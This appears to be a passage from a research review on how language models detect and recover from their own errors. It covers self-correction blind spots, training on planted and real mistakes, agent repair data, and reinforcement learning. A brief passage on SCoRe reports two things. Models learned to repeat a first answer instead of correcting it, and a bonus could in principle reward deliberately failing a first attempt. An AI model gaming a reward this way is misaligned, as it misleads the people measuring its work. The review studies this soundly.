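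Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data with too few examples of recovering from a mistake, because people who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in several training datasets. The median example had none in the ordinary assistant datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large datasets written by reasoning models. Reasoning models write much more, which must account for some of the difference.

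Stronger support comes from an experiment in which Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from reasoning models. The model's accuracy on GSM8K mistakes in its own reply rose from 2% to 36%. More than 98% of the examples weren't about mathematics, so the model must have learned a general habit of checking. The blind spot, which is the gap between accuracy on the user's mistakes and accuracy on the model's own, reportedly shrank by 76%. That figure slightly overstates the improvement, because accuracy on the user's mistakes fell from 65% to 56%.

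It's less clear that models fail to correct mistakes because the mistakes are their own. A mistake in the user's message comes just before a new reply, while one in the model's reply may come at the end of a complete answer, where a model would naturally stop. Tsui acknowledges that the test can't separate the effect of who made the mistake from the effect of where it appears. Nam and colleagues' results suggest that position matters more, because their models always started a new reply and did about equally badly regardless of who had given the wrong answer.

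Authorship affects how models rate text. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to another model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, gave higher scores to text labelled as their own than to text labelled as another's. But these were ratings of quality or harmfulness, and a model that favours its own text in such ratings could still catch an arithmetic error in it.

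The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, which is its greatest limitation. Tsui also took mistakes that three small models had made on their own and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models reached the right answer only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time. Without the two hardest sets of mathematics problems, the rates were still only 10.5% to 12.5%. Some of these successes may be luck, since a second attempt at a failed question sometimes works. So these models failed to reach the right answer for roughly nine in ten of their natural mistakes, even when the mistakes appeared to be someone else's.

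### Following a thought that the model can recognise as bad

Reasoning models show little or no blind spot in Tsui's test, but they have a related problem. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues tested five DeepSeek reasoning models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on four kinds of unhelpful passage: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, and a wrong solution to the right question. In one test, the model had to judge whether a passage was useful. In another, it had to continue its own chain of thought with the passage inserted at the start.

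The larger models were almost perfect at identifying reasoning about an unrelated question, such as a passage on photosynthesis when the question was about a polynomial. But they often followed the same passages when those appeared in their own reasoning. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its normal accuracy.

These failures occurred even though the model checked its work. The researchers read 30 failed attempts by the 70-billion-parameter model after a short irrelevant opening. It continued with the irrelevant topic in 28 of them. It rechecked its work at least once in 29, but only the details within its current line of reasoning. In 30 successful attempts, it detected that it was working on the wrong question in 16, recovered while writing the final answer in nine, and got the right answer by luck in five.

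Larger models were sometimes worse at recovering. When the opening was only the first tenth of an irrelevant passage, the smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times that of the largest, and two other families of reasoning models showed a similar pattern. With full-length passages, size made little difference. Sinha and colleagues also reported that self-conditioning increases with model size.

The models were bad, however, at identifying wrong solutions to the right question. They were much worse at judging a solution than at solving the question themselves. That may be partly because the test instructions told them not to solve the question, which ruled out the most obvious way of checking.

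In Yang and colleagues' test, adding "But wait, let me think again" helped less than "Wait" had in Tsui's. It raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points after wrong solutions and full-length passages about an altered question, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level. Telling the models in advance to look for mistakes made almost no difference. A likely reason for the smaller gain is that many of Tsui's errors were isolated and easy to spot without any hint about where they were, whereas Yang and colleagues used whole chains of faulty reasoning.

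### Corrections that models never mention

A model can also correct a mistake without saying so. Phan and colleagues planted an arithmetic error at the start of a reasoning model's chain of thought, then compared the conclusion of the reasoning with the final answer. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted error was 3 + 4 = 6, and the reasoning concluded that Janet makes $20. In its final answer, the model added the numbers again, got 7, and correctly gave $18.

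On GSM8K, three DeepSeek models gave a right answer after wrong reasoning in 55% to 77% of cases, but corrected the reasoning itself in less than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected its reasoning more often, in 43% of cases, and fixed only the final answer in 20%.

Phan and colleagues conclude that the models have a hidden ability to detect errors. Memorised answers can't explain the result, because it also appeared on new problems with different numbers and names. The models also didn't solve the question again from scratch, since the effect persisted when the researchers hid the question and left only the faulty reasoning. But there is still a simpler explanation, because the faulty reasoning contains the numbers 3 and 4, and a model that writes out the sum again will usually get it right, whether or not it has detected the error.

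Natural errors fit this explanation, because a model that got a step wrong by itself is likely to get it wrong again. In GSM8K attempts with no planted error, models seldom reached the right answer when their reasoning was wrong. The paper reports that this happened in at most 1.9% of all attempts. Its results work out to 5% to 11% of the attempts with wrong reasoning, about as low as Tsui's figures for natural mistakes.

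The researchers also looked for the ability in the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations from final answers that had silently fixed an error, then subtracted the average for ordinary answers. The words most closely associated with the difference included "Wait" and "Nope". Adding it to Qwen3-4B's activations raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. Without planted errors, the gains were small. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, no model solved more than one extra problem.

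Tsui found another such direction in the activations, one that distinguishes a mistake in the model's reply from the same mistake in a user's message. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's activations towards the user-message end of this direction raised its accuracy from 2% to 26% on GSM8K problems where the mistake was in its own reply. The word "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it must trigger correction in some other way.

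### Signs of error that don't reach the text

Models may hold information about errors that they never use. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes models whose activations encode a relevant fact about their context although neither their words nor their later behaviour reflects it. A simple classifier can read such a fact from the activations, which shows that the information is there but not that the model has noticed it.

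*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) borrows a distinction from psychology that may explain when models can notice their mistakes. If the same signal both selects an answer and determines the model's confidence in it, that confidence can't reveal that the answer is wrong. Detecting the error requires an evaluation that is partly independent of that signal. People make a similar evaluation when they can't recall a name but know that a suggested one is wrong.

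A model's uncertainty about its next token is a cruder sign of error, and one that outsiders can measure. The usual measure is entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and grows as it spreads its bets. Zhu and colleagues found that entropy jumps where reasoning first goes wrong and stays higher in the faulty passages that follow.

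Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, used entropy and similar measures to predict whether an attempt would end in a wrong answer. They compared predictions based on the whole attempt with predictions based on only its first 128 to 2,048 tokens. If an opening predicts failure better than the whole attempt does, they call this committed failure, because the model seems to have settled on a wrong path early and its later uncertainty adds only noise. If the whole attempt predicts failure best, they call it persistent uncertainty. They classed 14 of 23 combinations of model and test as committed failure and the other nine as persistent uncertainty.

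The division is less firm than it sounds. The paper counts it as a success that openings did better in all 14 committed cases, but it classified those cases as committed because openings did better in them. The average advantage was also only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The same scale is roughly the average share of alarms that turn out to be justified. On graduate-level science questions, uncertainty within a single attempt scored about 0.42, whereas disagreement among 15 attempts scored about 0.78. A model that stopped to recheck whenever it was uncertain would therefore interrupt a lot of sound reasoning. Disagreement was the better predictor in all three cases tested. In principle, it can miss an error when a model is committed to a wrong path, because the model may give the same wrong answer every time, but one of the three cases was a failure of this kind.

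### Getting back to the topic

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) kept pushing a model's activations towards an unrelated concept while it answered a question. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probabilities and pushed it towards body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sound explanation of probability.

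Llama 3.3 70B started again in 7.4% of its answers, and in 3.8% it both started again and improved. Four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. The method counts only openly announced restarts, so it may have missed cases where models drifted back to the topic without saying so.

Reading the off-topic text in its own reply was evidently enough to make the model start again, without sensing the disturbance. When the researchers copied that text into the reply of an undisturbed Llama 3.3 70B, it started again in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases. The disturbed model did so in 2% to 3% of cases in the matching comparison. About 95% of the undisturbed model's restarts succeeded, compared with about half of the disturbed model's.

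In these results, how often a model starts a correction is separate from how often the correction succeeds. The undisturbed model left the off-topic text in place at least 86% of the time, though it could probably tell the text was off-topic, since large models in Yang and colleagues' test identified irrelevant text almost perfectly when asked. When it did start again, it almost always succeeded. Telling the disturbed model to stop if it noticed itself drifting raised its restarts from 7.4% to 31.7%, but about half of them succeeded either way. McKenzie and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction, which made it start again more often but no more likely to succeed.

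Announcing the mistake may itself help. With the disturbance still on, the model's continuations scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance when it started from nothing, 30.4 when it started from on-topic text that the researchers supplied, and 54.5 when it continued from its own correction. A correction seems to do more than add relevant text, although the model's choice of words may simply have made the topic clearer.

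### Detecting, saying and acting

Saying that there is a mistake matters least of the three links. Phan and colleagues' models often corrected planted errors without mentioning them, and Silver and colleagues also saw both unspoken and explicit corrections, with a range in between. Conversely, in nearly all of the failures that Yang and colleagues read, the 70-billion-parameter model they tested stopped to reconsider but didn't notice that it was working on the wrong question.

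Models can usually recognise obvious errors, such as a wrong answer to 1 + 1 or a paragraph on the wrong subject, but they often don't check for them until something prompts them to. Adding the word "Wait" reduces this failure, and reasoning models have largely overcome it for simple mistakes.

Natural errors in reasoning are harder to detect. The three small models Tsui tested rarely recovered from theirs, even when the errors appeared in a user's message, and the reasoning models Phan and colleagues tested rarely gave a right answer after reasoning that had gone wrong on its own. Neither experiment measures detection directly, since a model might detect an error and still be unable to solve the problem. But natural errors are the ones models have to recover from in practice, so detection is probably the step of recovery that fails most often in reasoning. Nearly all of this evidence comes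 from small or medium-sized open models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well differ.

Mistakes may be easier to notice in long agent tasks, because a failed command or an error message often reveals that something is wrong. But command-line agents usually noticed the problem and still failed, and computer-use agents that recognised an inherited error succeeded only slightly more often than those that didn't. Knowing that something has gone wrong is less useful than knowing which step caused it, which is what Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2.

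## Can training on examples of mistakes and repairs teach recovery?

Training on mistakes and their repairs can raise a model's success rate a lot, though much of the gain may come from making fewer mistakes rather than repairing more of them. The results also conflict. One group inserted random mistakes into a model's training data and raised its accuracy on long word problems from 78% to 94%. Another group imitated the mistakes that models really make and saw almost no gain on multiplication. A common explanation, which the evidence only partly supports, is that models learn to repair only the mistakes they practise on, so they need to practise on their own mistakes.

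### The recipe

Each training example, or record, starts with a mistake, which can come from a program, a person, another model or the model itself. The mistake stays in the text, because the model has to learn what to do when its context contains one. Next comes a repair that a program or a person has checked, and usually the rest of the solution. Training then makes the repair more likely without making the mistake more likely. In symbols, it minimises

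loss = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | all earlier tokens),

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gives it. Setting mₜ to 0 for the mistake and 1 elsewhere is called masking. The model still reads the masked tokens but gets no push to write them.

The carrying error in 1,234 × 5,678 comes from a record of this kind by Wu and colleagues:

| Text in the record | Does the model learn to write it? |
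|---|---|
| Four correct lines that multiply 1,234 by 8, 7, 6 and 5 | Yes |
| 9,872 + 86,380 = 106,252 (planted error) | No |
| "Ah! I made a mistake" | Yes |
| 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252 | Yes |
| 96,252 + 740,400 = 836,652 | Yes |
| 836,652 + 6,170,000 = 7,006,652 | Yes |

The repair is trivial to check here because the program that planted the error has the correct line. For an agent's task, checking a repair may require finishing the task and testing the computer's final state.

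### Mistakes from the start of training

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, put mistakes into pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. They trained models from scratch on word problems written by a program. In one problem, the number of film studios at a school equals the number of daypacks in each dance studio plus the number of messenger backpacks in each film studio. The arithmetic is easy. The hard part is ordering the steps, because the model must work out the quantities that another quantity depends on first. The typical mistake is to start calculating a quantity before everything it depends on is known.

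The researchers planted this kind of mistake in the training text. Before each step, their program had a chosen probability of inserting the name of a quantity that couldn't be worked out yet, followed by a marker meaning "go back". The correct step came next, and the wrong name stayed in the text. All models trained on the same number of tokens, so the training text with mistakes contained fewer problems.

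The training problems needed at most 15 operations, and on new problems of that length the models were nearly perfect either way. The mistakes made a difference on longer problems. These are the results at 23 operations:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 78% |
| Mistakes inserted with probability 0.5 | 94% |
| Cheap fake mistakes, probability 0.2 | 91% |
| Correct solutions, then light fine-tuning on mistakes | At most 83% |
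| Correct solutions, then full retraining on mistakes, probability 0.2 | 88% |

Masking was unnecessary. After training with a mistake probability of 0.2, models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Models may be able to train on many mistakes without learning to make them because the mistakes are spread over many different wrong steps. Suppose that at some point there are two correct next steps and eight possible wrong ones, and that half of the records contain a wrong one. Each correct step then has a probability of 25% and each wrong step about 6%, so a model that picks the most likely step still picks a correct one.

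A program can make the fake mistakes without understanding the problem. It copies the name of a quantity from later in the same solution and marks it as a mistake. With fake mistakes at a probability of 0.5, accuracy fell to 61%, well below what the models achieved without any mistakes in their training data. A likely reason is that some of the copied quantities could already have been calculated at that point, so the examples taught models to take back correct steps.

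The claim that fine-tuning can't teach this skill rests on results from a light method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The 83% accuracy figure comes from the slides that accompany the paper, *Physics of Language Models*. With the smallest additions, accuracy fell well below the original 78%. Fine-tuning all the weights did work, but it used as much text as pretraining had. These models had also been pretrained on text without corrections, whereas ordinary pretraining text contains people correcting themselves.

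### What the internal states register

Ye and colleagues also looked for signs of error inside models trained only on correct solutions. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's activations just after it had named the next quantity, whether that quantity could be worked out yet. The classifier was right 99% of the time over all quantities, but it detected a model's first mistake about 60% of the time. The lower figure is the relevant one for recovery, and it fits the general pattern that a model's own mistakes are harder to detect than arbitrary ones.

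A model can detect a mistake after making it because naming a quantity changes what it has to compute. Before writing the name, the model is choosing among many candidates. Afterward, it can process just that quantity and check whether the values needed to calculate it are available.

Acting on this signal helped little. Whenever a detector reported a mistake, the researchers deleted the step and had the model write it again, up to ten times per solution. This raised accuracy from 78% to 80%. According to the slides, even a perfect detector added only about seven points. Each retry was another random sample from the same faulty probabilities, whereas training on corrections had changed what a model was likely to write after a mistake.

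### Planted errors that did not prepare models for their own

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three existing models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on solutions with planted errors. They took the idea from developers of self-driving cars, who had shifted the camera's position at random and trained the program to steer back to the middle of the lane. In the training data, 80% of the solutions were entirely correct and 20% contained one to four errors. They also trained a second copy of each model only on correct solutions.

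Training on planted errors raised accuracy on four-digit multiplication by less than five points. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B gained roughly ten points and Gemma 3 1B gained nothing. The models had learned to handle planted errors, but this rarely carried over to natural ones. In multiplication, Gemma recognised 83% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones, and Qwen corrected 99% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones.

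The difficulty of checking an answer can't be the whole explanation for Qwen's poor recognition of natural errors. Wu and colleagues first suspected that multiplication was a bad test, because checking a product is about as hard as computing it, so they added Sudoku, where a move is easy to check against the rules. Qwen was even worse at recognizing natural errors in Sudoku. Changing the randomness of the output or giving the correction more weight in training made no important difference either.

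The planted errors were also realistic. The generator could reproduce nearly all of the models' multiplication errors. For 70% of Qwen's errors in one sample, it had more than a 15% chance of producing exactly the same wrong line at that point.

Planting errors couldn't reproduce the connection between an error and the model's own weaknesses. Planted errors fall mostly on sums that the model can do, so it can catch nearly all of them by working out the line again and objecting if the answer differs. This rule fails on a natural error, because the model gets the same wrong line when it works it out again. This would also explain why Qwen sometimes announced a mistake and then wrote the same wrong line again. The problem hardly arises in driving, because a car half a metre off course looks much the same whether the program drifted there or a developer moved the camera.

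### Learning from the real failures of agents

Hu and colleagues trained on real failures instead. They had set aside 377 long office tasks for training when they built their benchmark of inherited errors. Six agents attempted these tasks, and the researchers cut off the failed runs at or after the mistake that caused the failure. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model they wanted to train, then tried to finish each task from there.

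The model needed hints to produce a repair. The first hint named the faulty step, the second added the evidence that contradicted it, and the third also listed the affected data. The model had eight attempts with each hint, and if all failed, another model got one attempt. A program checked whether the task had been completed, and the first successful attempt became the repair. The researchers then removed the hints, so that each record contained only the task, the faulty history and the repair.

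This produced 8,577 records. The other model made about 3,350 attempts, so Qwen itself must have written at least three-fifths of the repairs. As a control, the researchers trained another copy of Qwen on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same tasks. The recovery tests start from failures of the original Qwen on separate tasks:

| Training | Recognises the error | Partial score after an error | Completes the task after an error | Clean start, MyPCBench | Clean start, Odysseys |
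|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Repairs | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

The partial score is the weighted share of a task's requirements that the agent met. In the last three columns, a task counts as completed if any of three attempts succeeds.

Models clearly learned more from the repairs than from the successful runs, and the control shows that extra practice on the same tasks can't fully explain the difference. But the control doesn't match the two sets of records for difficulty. Every repair comes from a run in which an agent had failed, so the repairs may also contain more practice at difficult steps.

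The MyPCBench scores overstate how well the training carries over to new tasks, because the researchers built the training tasks by combining MyPCBench tasks. The control has the same advantage, so the comparison between 24.5% and 13.8% is still informative. Odysseys, whose tasks are on live websites, is a better test of new situations, and training on the repairs helped there too.

The recognition results are harder to interpret because every training record and recovery test contains an error. A model that had learned to distrust all earlier work would also score higher, and the tests include no error-free histories that would reveal false alarms. Still, the trained model did better from a clean start, so any extra suspicion can't have done much harm.

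The trained model still rarely made a complete repair. It completed 4.7% of the tasks when it took over immediately after the root cause, 1.8% when it took over 15 steps later, and none at 20 or 25 steps.

The model did better with failures inherited from Kimi-K3, a much stronger agent. When it took over immediately, it completed 16.6% of those tasks, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3 itself. When it took over after 25 steps, it completed 8.8%. Better detection can't explain the improvement, because the model recognised fewer of Kimi-K3's errors than of the original Qwen's. Kimi-K3 had probably done more of the task correctly. In the Sweetgreen case, the trained model took over at the step where Kimi-K3 had failed to open the order history, noticed the problem and recovered.

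### Human errors and agents' errors

A more direct test of the source of errors comes from Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read screenshots, on several sets of 100,000 steps from computer tasks. In three of the sets, 90,000 steps were ordinary ones by people, and only the remaining 10,000 differed:

| The other 10,000 steps | Recognises an inherited error | Completes the task after one | Clean start, OSWorld |
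|---|---|---|---|
| More ordinary steps by people | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| People's repairs of their own errors | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Agents' repairs of agents' errors | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% |

Training on human errors barely helped. Bu and colleagues attribute this to people and agents making different kinds of errors. People's errors are mostly misclicks that they notice immediately, whereas agents often misjudge a plan or their own progress, and the mistake may not show until several steps later.

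However, the sets differ in more than their source. The agents' repairs also cover longer stretches of work and come from a different process. The recovery test also consists of agents' errors, which favours the third set. The errors in that set came from three other agents rather than the trained model, so if practice on them helps this much, a model may need only errors that resemble its own.

How the repairs were collected also mattered. Bu and colleagues compared training sets with the same number of repair steps and a similar budget for generating them. Training on many attempts at each task gave 12.1% success after an error. Success rose to 18.1% when the researchers also restarted failed runs near the mistake, with advice drawn from other attempts at the task. It reached 22.1% when they also restarted successful runs at points where the agent was likely to go wrong.

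Clean-start success peaked at 21.4% when repairs made up a tenth of the data, but fell to 14.8% at three-tenths, lower than with no repairs. The trained models sometimes wasted steps reconsidering work that was fine.

### Deleting the failed branch

All of these methods leave the mistake in the model's context, where it may make similar mistakes more likely. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) trains models to request its removal. The models number each step and can write a backtrack command that names an earlier step. A program then deletes everything after that step and leaves a short note about what went wrong.

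Training began with correct solutions. The model then tried to continue from various points in those solutions, while a checker for each task marked steps that broke the rules or led to a dead end. Each failed branch became a training example in which the correct response was to return to the step before the branch. The researchers repeated this over several rounds, so later examples came from a model already trained on earlier ones.

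| Task | Correct solutions only | With failed branches |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden graph (Qwen3-0.6B) | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| Small Sudoku, mixed difficulty (Qwen3-4B) | 65% | 82% |
| Small Sudoku, hardest puzzles (Qwen3-4B) | 48% | 66% |
| Blocksworld, stacking blocks in a set order (Qwen3-4B) | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The abstract gives a smaller gain for Blocksworld, of 13 points, but the paper's detailed results show 21.

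The hidden graph works like a maze in which the model sees only the exits from its current position. A reasonable move can lead to a dead end several moves later, so a model that never turns back needs luck to reach the goal. Training on correct paths alone was therefore bound to do badly, and comparing against it inflates the gain. Dead ends are also obvious on arrival, so the model didn't have to detect subtle mistakes. It did have to decide where to return to, and in 48% of its backtracks it chose exactly the last good position.

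In the Sudoku experiments, models did better when the program left a note after deleting a failed branch than when it left none. Without a note, the model has the same context as before and may well make the same choice. Deleting the branch but leaving a note seems a good compromise, since the model keeps the information without the mistake staying in its context. But this works only for text, not for actions such as sending a message.

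These Sudoku results also suggest that light fine-tuning can teach correction, since the researchers used a version of low-rank adaptation. But the model's earlier training probably included many corrections, and the program handled part of the correction by deleting the branch.

### Does the source of the errors explain the disagreement?

Ye and colleagues' models improved greatly when trained on random planted mistakes. They are a clear exception to the idea that models need to practise on their own errors, which predicts that only such practice should work.

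*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) also reports an exception in the other direction. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on repairs of the models' own errors in mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol marked an error in each failed attempt and wrote an instruction for repairing it. A copy of the Qwen model, also given a worked solution, then wrote the repair. The researchers kept the repairs that reached the right answer and made sense without the solution.

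These repairs replaced a quarter, half or all of another kind of training, in which a copy of the model with access to the solution supplies a target for every token. The models became better at predicting repairs for questions they hadn't seen. But when continuing from an error, models trained on any of the three mixtures did worse than those given only the other training. With repairs alone, accuracy on five mathematics competitions fell by 7.3 points for the smaller model and 2.4 for the larger, compared with no training.

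This small pilot tested recovery on only 25 questions for one model and 20 for the other, and the untrained models already got 86% to 92% right. It shows that practice on a model's own errors doesn't guarantee a gain, but not that such practice is useless.

Another of Qiu and Agarwal's experiments suggests a reason. Access to a worked solution raised Qwen3-4B's success rate after an error from 66% to 88.5%. But when models with the solution were asked whether a piece of reasoning was correct so far, they flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the faulty pieces. They could apparently get back on track by following the solution, without finding the mistake. A student model trained on such a repair gets an example of reasoning that changes course, but the example may contain no sign that it needed to. Hu and colleagues' hints could cause the same problem. In most of the failures in their test set, the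 first explicit sign of the error appeared only at the final step, so a history cut off earlier may contain little that reveals it.

| Study | Source of the mistakes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | A program | Large gain in accuracy |
| Wu and colleagues | A program imitating models' errors | Little or no gain in multiplication, some in Sudoku |
| Bu and colleagues | Three other agents | Much better than human errors |
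| Hu and colleagues | Six agents, including the original model | Better recognition, few complete repairs |
| Beresnev and colleagues | The model itself, over several rounds | Large gains |
| Qiu and Agarwal | The model itself | No reliable gain in recovery |

Small Sudoku puzzles allow the closest comparison between planted errors and a model's own. Training on planted errors added at most about ten points, while training on the model's own failed branches added 17 or 18. Beresnev and colleagues also trained a fresh copy of their model once on all the examples collected over the rounds. It solved 69% or 74% of the mixed puzzles, depending on how the examples had been generated, while the models trained round by round solved 81% or 82%. These results fit the idea that a model learns best from its own current errors. But the round-by-round models were also trained differently in other ways,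 and Wu and colleagues used smaller models and didn't delete the mistakes.

The tasks also differ in whether the context reveals the mistake. In Ye and colleagues' problems, a model can look back and see that an ingredient is missing. In the hidden graph, it reaches a dead end. In multiplication, nothing in the context reveals a carrying error, so the model has to redo a sum it has just got wrong. Planted errors may be good practice when the evidence of a mistake is the same whoever made it, but poor practice when the only evidence is the model's own recalculation. Wu and colleagues' Sudoku result doesn't fit this explanation neatly, although half of the errors they planted in the puzzles were moves that broke no rule but weren't yet forced, which are harder to spot.

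The studies also differ in how much training they used and when. Ye and colleagues taught correction throughout pretraining, while Qiu and Agarwal made 48 updates to a finished model. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to attempt corrections without making it better at them. After McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, it started again more often but no more successfully. However, the researchers were still disturbing the model's activations during these attempts, which may have limited how good any correction could be.

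The source of the errors therefore explains part of the disagreement. It best explains the failure on multiplication and the poor results with human errors, but it can't explain why random mistakes worked in pretraining.

### Fewer mistakes or more repairs?

Higher accuracy after this training doesn't prove that a model has learned to recover. Training examples that label a step as wrong also teach the model which steps to avoid, and the repairs give it more examples of good work.

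The clearest sign of this comes from Blocksworld. Over three runs, the model trained on failed branches solved nearly 700 tasks that the other models didn't. Backtracking helped in only about 11% of them, so in the rest the model evidently found a better path from the start.

The same may be true of Wu and colleagues' Sudoku results. Qwen gained roughly ten points, but it recognised only 8% of natural errors at the next step. If it recognised its own errors no more often, immediate repairs could have saved at most 8% of the puzzles it would otherwise have failed, which is less than the gain. Hu and colleagues' model more than doubled its clean-start success on MyPCBench, but completed only 1.9% of tasks after an inherited error. Repairs could still account for much of its improvement, because the recovery test leaves out errors that the original model undid, which are probably the easier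 ones.

On the hidden graph, by contrast, recovery clearly accounted for most of the improvement. The trained model backtracked about twice per problem and took 11 steps on average, although the direct route took five. Ye and colleagues' results fit either explanation. With mistakes inserted at a probability of 0.2, accuracy on the longest of their medium problems rose by 14 points, and up to 0.3 corrections per problem would be enough to produce that gain.

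The difference between avoiding mistakes and recovering from them matters most in long tasks with lasting consequences. A model that has only learned to make fewer mistakes will fail less often, but it will be no better at recovering from the mistakes it still makes.

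## Does reinforcement learning teach models to recover?

Reinforcement learning teaches models to recover from some mistakes, most clearly when they act as agents and see the results of their actions. It makes models far more accurate in written reasoning, but much of the gain seems to come from better first attempts, as it did when models were trained on examples of corrected mistakes.

### What a reward for the final answer teaches

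Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning doesn't need someone to supply the repair, only a way to check the answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, points out that for many tasks the correct steps are hard to demonstrate but the result is easy to check, for example by running a program's tests. The model's attempts contain the mistakes it currently makes, and an attempt that repairs a mistake earns the same reward as one that avoided it.

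Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO, or a close relative. It gives attempt i the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards,

where rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the average and standard deviation cover a group of attempts at the same problem. Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the weight is positive and less likely if it's negative. When a model makes a mistake and repairs it, training therefore reinforces the mistake along with the repair. The mistake still becomes rarer over many attempts, because on average it lowers the chance of success.

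The reward doesn't favour recovering from mistakes over avoiding them. Suppose a model makes a wrong start in 20% of its attempts, and solves the problem 80% of the time after a right start and 30% of the time after a wrong one. It succeeds 70% of the time overall. Halving the number of wrong starts would raise that to 75%, and so would halving the gap between the two success rates by raising the lower one to 55%. But the model can practise recovery only in attempts that start wrong, and these become rarer as it learns to avoid them. Once only 2% of attempts start wrong, a group of 16 usually contains none.

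### Two attempts at each problem

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this problem by making correction a separate part of the task. Its method, SCoRe, gives the model two attempts. Between them, the model receives an instruction to correct any error there might be in the first. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of the problems in a mathematics test at the first attempt and only 41.4% at the second.

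The researchers first fine-tuned the model to imitate records in which its second attempt had fixed its first, but second-attempt accuracy stayed at 41.2%. Training on pairs of wrong and right solutions worked better, at 54.2%. When they added pairs in which both solutions were right, the model stopped correcting anything. Training on pairs collected in advance also made the model better at correcting the old first attempts in that data but worse at correcting its own new ones.

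Ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded the second attempt didn't teach the model to correct itself either. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them didn't grow, because the model learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it. On the training problems, this can get as much reward as real correction.

SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model for changing how it writes the first, so it can't succeed simply by answering better at the start. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two attempts and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. A model that turns a wrong answer into a right one earns 1 + α in total, one that is right twice earns 2, and one that spoils a right answer earns 1 − α. With α above 1, deliberately failing first would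 pay better than being right twice, if the first attempt gets credit for the total. There's little sign that this happened, since first attempts improved in mathematics and hardly changed in code:

| Share of all problems | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Gemini 1.5 Flash, before | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
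| Mathematics, after SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Code, Gemini 1.0 Pro, before | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Code, after SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

The paper's main result is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction on mathematics. Before training, the model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points between attempts; after training, it rose by 4.4. Of the improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of wrong answers the model corrected rose only from about 10% to 14.5%. In code, most of the improvement came from correcting wrong answers.

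A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts scored 61.8% in mathematics on its first attempt and 59.4% on its second. The training had made the model more accurate but had not taught it to improve its own answers. Later work has adjusted the reward. For example, *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives a wrong second answer a tenth of the full reward if it differs from the first, to discourage the model from repeating its answer.

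### Where "wait" comes from

In 2025, DeepSeek described an "aha moment" during the reinforcement learning of its R1 model, when the model wrote "wait" and re-evaluated its approach. This suggested that rewarding correct answers had created reasoning models' habit of rechecking their work.

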